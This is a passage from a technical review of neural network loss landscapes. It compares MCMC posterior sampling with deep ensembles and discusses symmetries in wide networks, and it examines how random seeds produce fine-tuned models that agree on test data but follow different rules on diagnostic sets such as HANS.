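| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | LPPD | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Loss (lower is better) | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
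| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The improvements are mostly in the predicted probabilities. Raising the LPPD from −0.30 to −0.26 raises the typical probability of the correct label from 74 to 77 percent, while accuracy hardly changes. In the last row, ordinary training does better. Only the first two networks are compared with a deep ensemble, so any improvement in the other rows could come from averaging several networks instead of using one. None of the measures shows how many modes the chains visited.

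The gains are much larger on small datasets. Kobialka and colleagues found that a single chain reached an LPPD of −0.15 and an accuracy of 94.4 percent on the ionosphere dataset, which has 351 radar measurements in two classes. An ensemble of 8,000 trained networks reached −0.29 and 91.5 percent. Sommer and Rügamer report that an ensemble needed 35 members to match one chain of 1,000 samples on airfoil, a set of 1,503 noise measurements from wing sections.

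On ionosphere, the 8,000 training endpoints came from many different places in weight space, while the chain explored only one neighbourhood. Sampling typical weights around one solution was evidently more useful there than collecting endpoints from many locations. With so few examples, many functions near a solution fit the data well, and the endpoint represents them poorly. A sampled member took about 8 times as long as a trained one on ionosphere and 12 times as long on airfoil, but sampling added only about 25 percent to the time for the small CIFAR-10 ResNet.

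These findings differ from those of Jordahn and colleagues, who found that local structure rarely improved ensembles of 10 or 20 networks on familiar data. Dataset size and the quality of the local samples may each explain part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, where the two lines of work are easier to compare, both found that sampling had a small benefit over a plain ensemble.

### Using the optimiser's record of the landscape

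*Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to speed up the second stage. A sampler moves inefficiently when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, because the steepest direction limits the step size. One remedy is to give the simulated particle a different mass for each weight. If the loss is $\frac12\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2$ and weight $i$ has mass $m_i$, the weight oscillates with period $2\pi\sqrt{m_i/h_i}$. With equal masses, a direction with $h=100$ oscillates ten times as fast as one with $h=1$, whereas setting $m_i=h_i$ makes all the periods the same.

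The curvatures $h_i$ take a lot of computation, but AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Schlager and colleagues used these averages to set the masses. For stability, they averaged the values within each layer, so every weight in a layer had the same mass. They tested the method on two regression tasks, two image collections and a language-modelling task. The table shows the average improvement over a plain deep ensemble.

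| Source of the masses | Improvement in accuracy or error | Improvement in predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.17% | 7.30% |
| Last gradient | 1.26% | 10.1% |
| Running average of gradients | 1.22% | 9.29% |
| Running average of squared gradients | 1.31% | 9.29% |
| Adaptation during a sampling warm-up | 0.50% | 3.81% |

Most of the gain came from sampling itself, since equal masses already gave much of it. The adaptive sampler did worst even though, unlike the others, it had a warm-up period. Schlager and colleagues found that its adaptation overwrote the information from training and gave all the chains similar masses. They suggest that this made the ensemble less diverse, but they compared the masses and not the functions that the chains sampled, so this remains a conjecture.

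### What separate starting points add

Separate chains can reach regions that no single chain would reach in the available time. They can also run in parallel, while one long chain has to draw its samples in sequence, and those samples may be strongly correlated. Sommer and Rügamer therefore recommend many short chains started from trained networks over one long chain. In the HMC experiment, the advantage was small for a fixed amount of computation, but each chain was exceptionally long.

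If separate chains never cross between regions, the share of pooled samples in each region reflects how often training reaches it, not how much posterior probability it has. Deep ensembles have the same bias, and running the chains longer does not remove it. Estimating posterior shares requires chains that cross between regions or a separate estimate of each region's evidence.

Other methods explore the region around one solution. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, start many copies of a trained network at the same weights and assign each a random direction. They repeatedly move each copy a short distance in its direction, then lower its loss with a few gradient steps. This finds low-loss weights with little compute, but it has no acceptance rule to make the copies visit regions in proportion to their probability. The method also assumes that nearby solutions form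 a connected surface, so it cannot be used to test whether they do.

### Whether the approximations behave like Bayesian models

Good predictions do not guarantee that an approximation follows the rules of Bayesian updating. One such rule is that the order of the data should not matter. A model that learns from a first dataset $D_1$ and then from a second dataset $D_2$ should reach the same posterior as one that sees both together:

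$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)\propto p(D_2\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_1).$$

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, 2025) tested common approximations to the posterior on artificial regression problems and real image classification. The methods included the Laplace approximation, SWAG, variational inference and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Variational inference fits a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the posterior, and SGLD adds random noise to gradient steps computed on small batches. The approximations did not update consistently and lost information from old data when new data arrived. Their predictions also violated coherence requirements that exact Bayesian predictions satisfy.

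Keeping only one mode is one way for such a failure to arise. Suppose that after the first dataset region A has 90 percent of the probability and region B has 10 percent, and that the second dataset is 100 times as likely under B. The exact posterior then gives B a share of

$$\frac{0.1\times100}{0.9\times1+0.1\times100}\approx0.92 .$$

An approximation that kept only region A after the first dataset has no way to recover B.

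Pituk and colleagues urge particular care when a network has to keep learning, choose its own training examples or transfer to a new task. Their findings also matter for studies of modes, because an approximation that misrepresents how probability shifts between solutions is likely to misrepresent how common each strategy is. The same caution applies to SGLD, even though it is a sampler. Izmailov and colleagues point out that it omits the acceptance step and that the noise from small batches changes the distribution it samples.

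### What happens in wider networks

Kobialka and colleagues studied how spare hidden units change the posterior. Their simplest example has one input, $M$ hidden units without an activation function, and one output:

$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x .$$

The network has $2M$ weights but can represent only a straight line through the origin, so the data determine a single number, the slope $\beta=\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. With one hidden unit and $\beta=1$, the two weights must multiply to 1. Plotted against each other, they form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. When the prior is not too strong, the posterior has a butterfly shape.

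With more units, each contributes only part of the slope. For a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$ and a fixed slope $\beta$, each weight has mean zero and variance close to $\tau^2$. With $M$ units, the covariance between a unit's two weights is $\beta/M$. If $\beta=\tau^2=1$, their correlation is about 0.1 with 10 units and 0.01 with 100. As $M$ grows, a plot of the two weights therefore changes from two branches to a nearly round cloud like the prior.

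The data are as informative as before, since the slope is still exactly 1. But a plot of two weights no longer shows this, because the constraint applies to the sum over all the units. Kobialka and colleagues call the resemblance between individual weights and the prior "prior conformity".

### How units share a role

In ReLU networks, several units can take over the role of one. Suppose that a unit has incoming weights and an outgoing weight that together form the vector $\omega^*$. One can replace it with $k$ units whose weights are

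$$\omega_m=\sqrt{\rho_m}\,\omega^*,\qquad \rho_m\ge0,\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{k}\rho_m=1 .$$

The incoming and outgoing weights of unit $m$ are the original weights multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$, so the unit supplies a fraction $\rho_m$ of the original output and has a fraction $\rho_m$ of the original squared weights. For example, a unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 2 can become two units, one with both weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to $\sqrt3$. The products of the weights are 1 and 3, which add up to the original 4, and the squared weights still add up to 8. The function and the density of a Gaussian prior are therefore the same however the unit is divided.

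Equal density does not make all divisions equally probable, because the volume around them differs. With $p$ inputs, Kobialka and colleagues derive a symmetric Dirichlet distribution for the shares:

$$p(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_k)\propto\prod_{m=1}^{k}\rho_m^{(p+1)/2-1}.$$

For five inputs and two units, this gives an average share of one half with a standard deviation of 0.19. Very unequal divisions are rare, and become rarer with more inputs. Rügamer compared the formula with samples from networks of up to 40 units, trained on data generated by a network with five hidden units. The distributions matched closely for groups of 2 to 14 units.

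When several hidden units share a role, more data do not determine how they divide it, because the division has no effect on the function. In a test with 40 hidden units, Rügamer increased the number of training examples from 64 to 16,384. The uncertainty in the function fell, but the uncertainty in the weights stayed almost constant. Spare units can therefore keep R-hat high for the weights after the predictions have converged. Rügamer proposes a correction that removes the variation between chains that shared roles can explain.

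A more general argument, which also applies to deeper networks, is that a network's outputs change approximately linearly with its weights close to a trained solution. With 1,000 training examples, one output per example and 10,000 weights, the data can constrain at most 1,000 directions in weight space. The posterior variance in the other 9,000 directions equals the prior variance, so the average variance of a weight is at least 90 percent of the prior's.

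Width can also help a sampler more simply, by making it less likely that every hidden unit is off. A ReLU unit passes no gradient when its input is negative, so a chain can get stuck where all the units are off. In a one-input network whose hidden weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, all $M$ units are off for a given positive input with probability $2^{-M}$, which is one in four for two units and about one in a million for 20.

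Wider networks do not always give better posterior predictions, though. In Rügamer's experiments with 64 training examples, the error of the pooled chains rose from 0.220 with five hidden units to 0.299 with 40. With 2,048 examples, the errors were 0.203 and 0.204.

### Millions of samples and smooth marginals

Kobialka and colleagues checked these ideas with far more samples than earlier studies. For airfoil, they used a network with four hidden layers of 16 units and drew 10 million samples, 1,000 from each of 10,000 chains. They drew 8 million for ionosphere and 1 million each for a bicycle-hire dataset and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They then plotted marginals, the distributions of one or two weights regardless of the others.

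In a small network with one hidden layer, the posterior marginals of the weights had distinct clumps and clear symmetric patterns. In larger networks, weights in the middle layers had smooth, round marginals much like the prior, but the marginals in the first and last layers were still often narrow or had several peaks. The correlations between weights were also intricate, so the posterior as a whole was far from identical to the prior. Chains in small networks stayed in separate modes, while chains in wider networks overlapped more and recovered a greater variety of functions.

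Kobialka and colleagues suggest that the lack of gaps points to a smooth, connected posterior. This is a reasonable conjecture, but smooth marginals can also come from isolated points. For example, a network could have 100 hidden units whose incoming weights are spread out like draws from a Gaussian, and a posterior concentrated tightly around its permuted copies. Across all the copies, the first unit's incoming weight takes each of the 100 values equally often, which gives a fairly smooth histogram. The weights of the first two units take 9,900 pairs of values, which would blur into a round cloud even though a chain in one copy might never reach another.

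The 10,000 airfoil chains were in a similar situation. Four layers of 16 units have about $1.9\times10^{53}$ possible orderings, so almost certainly no two chains started in the same ordering. Pooling their samples mixes the reordered copies and fills in the gaps in a plot, whether or not any chain could cross them.

Plots of two weights at a time could miss gaps even with unlimited samples and no copies. For example, if three weights have independent Gaussian distributions centred at zero and we keep only the combinations whose product is positive, any two of the weights are still independent and Gaussian, because the third can always have the sign that makes the product positive. But the remaining combinations form four separate regions, one for each pattern of signs, and every path between them passes through a point where the product is zero.

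### Connected regions with narrow passages

A simple example gives a stronger reason to think that spare units connect the copies. Suppose a network has three hidden units but needs only two. Unit 1 plays role A, unit 2 plays role B, and unit 3 is free. First, unit 3 gradually takes over A from unit 1. Unit 1, now free, takes over B from unit 2, and then unit 2 takes over A from unit 3. Units 1 and 2 have now exchanged roles, and the function and the prior density have stayed constant throughout.

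However, Rügamer proves that any such route between two assignments of units to roles must pass through a point where at least one unit's share is zero. The posterior has very little volume near such points. With five inputs and two units sharing a role, the Dirichlet formula gives a probability of about one in 100,000 that a particular unit's share is below 1 percent. A chain will therefore seldom enter this region, even though the density is constant along the route.

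Rügamer's experiments are consistent with this. Switches between copies were more common in wider networks than in narrow ones, but still rare. Kobialka and colleagues also say that a single chain is unlikely to move between assignments, and that a complete description of the posterior has to average over all of them. They caution that their analysis applies near the solutions with the smallest weights and does not determine the shape of the whole posterior.

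The main limitation for the question of strategies is that this route connects copies of one function, so it does not show that networks with different functions are connected. The HMC experiment is better evidence on that point, because its individual chains moved between networks that gave different answers.

### Why predictions level off after a few chains

Kobialka and colleagues also measured how the LPPD changed as they averaged over more chains. It rose quickly, began to level off after about 10 to 20 chains, and then kept rising slowly up to 10,000. They see this as reassuring, and it is for practical prediction, since a posterior with many important regions behind high barriers might need far more chains.

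The same curve would appear if every chain were stuck in its own mode, however. For the average of $K$ independently drawn predictions, the expected squared error has the form

$$b+\frac{v}{K},$$

where $b$ is the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many predictions and $v$ is the variance between individual ones. Ten predictions remove 90 percent of the removable error and 20 remove 95 percent, regardless of whether low-loss regions connect the networks behind them. The LPPD does not follow this formula exactly, but it has similarly diminishing returns.

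The LPPD can also level off before the chains have found rare solutions. If one start in 100 leads to a region with an unusual strategy, all 20 chains will miss it with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82 percent. It takes about 300 chains to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Adding that region to the average might barely change the LPPD, even if its networks give quite different answers on a diagnostic set.

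## Solutions that agree on test data and differ on new data

Networks trained on the same data can have almost identical accuracy on ordinary test examples but give very different answers on examples designed to distinguish one rule from another. The clearest evidence comes from language models that researchers fine-tuned many times, changing only the random seed. In some of these experiments, networks that behave differently also lie in different basins, but the match between behaviour and basin is far from exact.

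### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. To adapt it to a task, researchers usually add a small output layer, the classifier head, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

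The networks behaved very similarly on ordinary test examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and on average two networks gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. If their errors were independent, networks this accurate would agree on about 72 percent. All 100 networks labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set for detecting shortcuts. One such shortcut is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first, regardless of order. A model using this shortcut would wrongly answer that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer", while a model that uses syntax to determine who visited whom would not.

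The table shows accuracy on five kinds of pair where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| First sentence | Second sentence (does not follow) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
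| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

When the words overlapped and the second sentence did follow, every network was right at least 93 percent of the time, so the more accurate networks were not simply more reluctant to accept a pair. But none of the 100 used syntax consistently. Across all five kinds of pair, the best network reached only 55 percent, and every network failed on passive sentences. The seeds seem to have produced networks that rely on word overlap to different degrees, rather than two groups that each follow a distinct rule.

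D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of variation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In a structural failure, by contrast, the training data themselves reward the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a network that ignores the ink will be less accurate on such data. A structural failure should affect all well-trained networks alike, whereas underspecification makes them differ with arbitrary choices such as the seed. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. On HANS, the swapped sentences fit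 the description of underspecification, while the passive sentences look more like a shared failure.

### Barriers between the best and worst networks

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, but they did not examine the surface. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on straight lines between the same 100 networks. They also fine-tuned BERT 100 times on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 question pairs, some of which are duplicates, and 48 times on CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers.

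Each task has a diagnostic set. For MNLI, the researchers mainly used the HANS pairs in the table above. For QQP, they used PAWS-QQP, where reordering a question's words may change its meaning. For CoLA, they used sentences from papers that supplied no training examples.

The first comparison was between the five MNLI networks with the highest HANS accuracy and the five with the lowest. Loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low along lines connecting networks in the same group, but rose to a clear barrier along lines connecting networks from different groups. On the line between two of the low-accuracy networks, however, HANS loss fell well below its value at either end, so their basin contains networks with lower HANS loss than those found by training. The lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy.

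### The convexity gap

To compare all the networks, Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap. Let $\theta(t)=(1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B$ be a point on the line between two networks, and let $B$ be the barrier height. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le s<u\le 1}B\big(\theta(s),\theta(u)\big).$$

The whole line counts as one of the stretches, so the gap is never smaller than the barrier height. It can be larger if the loss dips before it rises, as in this example:

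| Position $t$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The barrier height is zero, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. But the loss has two valleys, at 0.25 and 0.75, and the ridge between them is 0.10 higher, so the convexity gap is 0.10. The two networks are on the outer slopes of different valleys, though judged by barrier height alone they would be in the same basin.

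Juneja and colleagues estimated each gap from the loss on 512 validation examples, measured at every tenth of the way along the line. They then grouped the networks with spectral clustering. This method uses the pairwise gaps to place the networks on a map, with networks close together if the gap between them is small, and then divides the map into groups. The MNLI networks formed one cluster of 88 and another of 12.

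A network's position relative to the two cluster centres predicted its HANS accuracy fairly well. The correlation was −0.65 with half of the 512 validation examples and stronger with all of them. It was only −0.49 when barrier height replaced the convexity gap. The validation loss is not part of the posterior, but gaps in the training loss were also strongly related to HANS accuracy.

### Syntax and unordered words

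The next table compares the clusters on each task. F1 combines the share of true duplicates that a network finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predicted and correct labels. The last column shows the difference between the clusters divided by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

| Task | Test data | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
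|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| | HANS word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| QQP | Ordinary | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | Matthews coefficient | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| | New linguistics papers | Matthews coefficient | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster accepts nine in ten of the false pairs with overlapping words. Juneja and colleagues conclude that its networks treat a sentence as an unordered set of words and that the larger cluster uses syntax. The larger cluster's higher accuracy alone would not show this, because that cluster might just be better in general. Stronger evidence comes from another part of HANS, where the first sentence contains a complete clause that does not follow from it, as in "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended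 the doctor", paired with "The senators ran". The networks that did well on these pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster. A network has to recognise the clause as a clause to be misled by it, so the larger cluster's errors also suggest that it uses syntax.

This crossed pattern is good evidence that the clusters use different strategies, and that one isn't just better than the other, but neither follows its supposed rule strictly. The larger cluster still accepts 70 percent of the false pairs with overlapping words. The smaller cluster doesn't always accept "The senators ran", as a strict overlap rule would, since all its words appear in the first sentence. It might instead respond to how similar the two sets of words are, which would favour pairs with identical words over pairs where the first sentence has many extra ones.

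The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP, and they are easier to tell apart on ordinary questions. On CoLA, a single network accounted for all the large gaps and formed its own cluster, and it did better than the other 47 on the new papers. If barriers and behaviour were unrelated, that network would still come first about once in 48 times, so the result is suggestive but hardly conclusive.

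Juneja and colleagues also considered whether the low HANS scores came from sharp minima, where a small change in the weights greatly raises the loss. They searched a small box around each MNLI network's weights for the highest loss and found that this measure of sharpness was a much worse predictor of HANS accuracy than cluster membership.

Longer training did not bring all the networks together either. On QQP, the researchers repeated the clustering at three stages of fine-tuning. Networks near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. Those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so the basins seem to have trapped them. Barriers early in a run may therefore help predict its eventual behaviour.

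### How closely basins and behaviour match

Sorting the 100 networks by HANS accuracy only roughly matches sorting them by basin, although *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two as essentially equivalent. The best of the 12 networks in the smaller cluster had a HANS accuracy of about 16 percent. If accuracies in the larger cluster are roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of its 88 members would score below that. Juneja and colleagues describe the relationship as continuous, since members of the larger cluster near the boundary behave a little more like the smaller cluster.

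The clusters also differ on ordinary test data, so basin membership might reflect a model's general quality. Juneja and colleagues reply that on MNLI the clusters overlap less on HANS than on ordinary examples, and that general quality cannot explain why the smaller cluster does better on the clause pairs. Their argument is convincing for MNLI, but for QQP they concede that the shortcuts PAWS-QQP tests may not be the real difference between the basins. They also measured the gaps and ordinary accuracy on the same validation examples, which could make the two appear more closely related than they are.

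Euclidean distance between the weights separates the networks about as well as the convexity gap does. Behaviour might therefore depend on how far apart two networks end up, and the barrier might be only a by-product of that distance. In the extreme case, all the networks would lie around one symmetrical hill, and the distance between any two would determine the gap. Juneja and colleagues found that, for the same increase in the gap, distance generally grows more within clusters than between them, which is evidence against a single symmetrical hill. This finding does not show whether distance or the barrier matters more for behaviour.

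*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured how far networks diverged after small changes to their weights during training. In image classifiers, networks that were farther apart had higher barriers between them. In BERT networks fine-tuned on QNLI, another inference task, distance and barrier height had little or no correlation. Testing such networks on a diagnostic set could show which of the two predicts behaviour, but Kwok and colleagues did not test which prediction rules the networks used.

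Two further experiments by Juneja and colleagues show that barriers between networks do not always correspond to differences in behaviour. In one, they trained the classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps but only slightly shifted the distribution of HANS accuracy, so networks without large barriers between them probably still behaved quite differently. In the other, they used RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a longer and slightly different pretraining. The gaps were similar in size to BERT's, but the networks formed no clear clusters and had much higher HANS accuracy.

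Unit permutations are unlikely to explain the barriers, because the networks started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of *Git Re-Basin* and found no better matching of units than the existing order, though the search may have missed one.

The basins are not isolated modes, though, because a curved path of nearly constant ordinary loss joined a network with high HANS accuracy to one with low accuracy. The HANS loss peaked partway along the path. A connected region of low mean loss can therefore contain networks that use different rules, although a small rise in mean loss can still mean a very large fall in posterior density.

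Each network is the endpoint of a short fine-tuning run from the same pretrained starting point, not a posterior sample. The 88 to 12 split therefore estimates how often this procedure reaches each basin rather than the basin's posterior probability. The experiment shows that different rules can fit the training data about equally well and that ordinary training finds more than one of them.

### Image classifiers trained to use different cues

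Lubana and colleagues deliberately produced networks with different strategies, then looked for low-loss paths between them. To CIFAR-10 photographs, they added a 3×3-pixel box whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, which is much easier to detect than an animal or a vehicle. Other networks were trained on the original photographs, which had no box.

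The researchers then moved the box to random positions, removed it, or replaced the photograph behind it. Moving the box sharply reduced the accuracy of the first kind of network but had no effect on the second, which is direct evidence that the two kinds use different strategies.

Lubana and colleagues could join the two kinds of ResNet-18 with a quadratic curve of low loss, but not with a straight line, even after reordering the units. Performance on the altered images changed along the curves, so the networks on a curve did not all use the same strategy. They also show that, with enough spare parameters, a continuous low-loss path always joins two solutions, whatever their strategies.

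This supports the view that a single connected region can contain several strategies. However, the two kinds of network were trained on different data. The network trained on images without boxes may also fit the images with boxes, but ordinary training on images with boxes strongly favours the easier cue. The experiment therefore shows that both solutions exist, but not that both have appreciable posterior probability.

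Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must have different strategies if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries. They prove this for a simplified model with one hidden layer. The conjecture is hard to test in larger networks because, when two networks have a barrier between them but respond alike to every intervention tried, researchers may have missed a permutation that removes the barrier or an intervention that reveals a difference. Even *Git Re-Basin* could not remove the barrier between ImageNet classifiers, and nobody has shown that those classifiers have different strategies in this sense.

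The converse of the conjecture is false, because two models can have opposite strategies and no barrier between them. For example, let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and suppose that $x_1$, $x_2$ and the label are always equal in the training data. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both fit perfectly, and so does every point on the line between them, because the weights always add up to 1. But if $x_1$ changes to 0, the first model's output becomes 0 and the second model's output stays the same. Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical and expect them when the two cues are about equally complex.

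### Changing a strategy by fine-tuning

If networks with low barriers between them tend to share strategies, fine-tuning that stays in the original basin should leave the strategy unchanged. Lubana and colleagues tested this by taking networks that used the box and fine-tuning them on photographs without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed connected to their starting points by a straight low-loss line, and they still responded to the box when it was added back. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped using the box. But even a small learning rate changed the strategy of a network trained with a box in every image, because it had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves.

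They then designed a fine-tuning method to create a barrier. One term in its loss function raises the loss along the line between the new network and the old one, up to a fixed limit. Another makes the network's internal responses to images with and without boxes more similar. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained on images, 60 percent of which had a box, and then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes.

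| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10 percent. The two methods produce networks that are almost equally accurate on photographs without boxes, but one network depends mostly on the box and the other hardly at all. Both extra terms were necessary, because the barrier pushes the network towards a different strategy and the second term determines which one.

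### Seed-dependent behaviour in later studies

More recent experiments confirm that random seeds can affect behaviour on new data, although most did not measure barriers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, at many network sizes, networks trained to add numbers do either well or badly on longer numbers depending on the seed, with few in between. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules gave perfect accuracy on familiar inputs. They could use a network's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on new ones.

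A network may also never settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) followed networks that could solve a language task using either sentence structure or word order. Accuracy on familiar data was stable in every run. On new data, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two until training ended. The rule such a run ends with may therefore depend on when training stops.

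McCoy and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning, and they expected more variation if the pretraining differed too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested pretraining seeds on an artificial task. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements did not include the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

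The final pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Most networks did well on unmixed examples, with a median accuracy of 89 percent, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 different seeds each. In most cases the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

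To find out why, they took networks that generalised badly and trained them to match the internal activations of one that generalised well. After fine-tuning, the retrained networks' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27 and 28 percent. When they were trained to match the good network's outputs instead, their accuracy stayed at about 7 percent, even though the outputs became more alike. Close agreement on ordinary data evidently did not reliably predict how the networks would behave after fine-tuning. But low accuracy may mean only that a network failed to learn a general rule, so the range of scores is weaker evidence of different strategies than the crossed pattern on HANS.

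Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining seeds per size. The models had to combine two separately learned facts to reach a conclusion. Accuracy ranged across seeds from 21 to 32 percent in the 160-million-parameter model and from 30 to 54 percent in the 410-million-parameter model. Matching a weak seed's activations to those of a strong seed again improved the weak seed, but only when the matching was done in the deeper layers.

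Pretraining may matter so much because fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities that a model already has. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found that adding one vector per layer, the same for every input, worked as well as a standard fine-tuning method on 17 tasks and 18 language models. If fine-tuning works this way, different fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model may reach only a small part of the possible solutions.

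### Evidence from larger language models

Seed differences on ordinary text may shrink as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predicted probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training and later converged again only in larger models. Models agreed less on rare words than on common ones. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, found that most runs followed very similar courses, with a few outliers. Neither result rules out differences on diagnostic sets, where the BERT networks differed despite agreeing closely on ordinary examples.

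*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models on HANS, fine-tuning OPT and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 sentence pairs from either MNLI or a similar collection, SNLI. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model was 96.1 percent accurate on SNLI and 58.8 percent accurate on HANS. Over three runs, its accuracy varied by only 0.1 points on SNLI but by 5.6 points on HANS. This resembles the BERT result, but three runs are too few to show whether the networks form groups.

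They also asked whether a model that does well on one diagnostic dataset does well on others. They tested checkpoints throughout each training run on seven datasets from outside the training data and removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy could predict. What remained of the scores correlated positively for some models and pairs of datasets and negatively for others. Success on HANS therefore does not reliably indicate a generally better strategy.

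Barriers do occur in larger language models. Kwok and colleagues found them between fine-tuned copies of OLMo, a model with billions of parameters, on a set of mathematics problems. Longer pretraining sometimes raised the barriers, both in OLMo and in BERT. Juneja and colleagues had suggested, based on RoBERTa, that longer pretraining might keep networks from settling in poor basins, so its effect is probably not simple.

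*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "basin" in another sense, to mean the region around a model in which random changes to its weights do not make its abilities collapse. The paper reports that larger models tolerate bigger changes. A wide region around one model does not imply that a straight low-loss line connects it to another model.

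Boglioni and colleagues measured behaviour but not barriers, and Kwok and colleagues did not test for rules when they measured barriers, so it is still unknown whether basins correspond to prediction rules in models of this size. Answering this would require fine-tuning one large model many times and measuring convexity gaps and diagnostic accuracy for every run.

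## Different internal algorithms for the same answers

Two networks can give identical answers but compute them differently, and comparing their outputs may not reveal the difference, however much data one collects. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example from small noisy networks. One network has feedback connections and the other is a simple chain, but their outputs have the same probabilities at a fixed delay after the input, so input-output tests at that delay cannot tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

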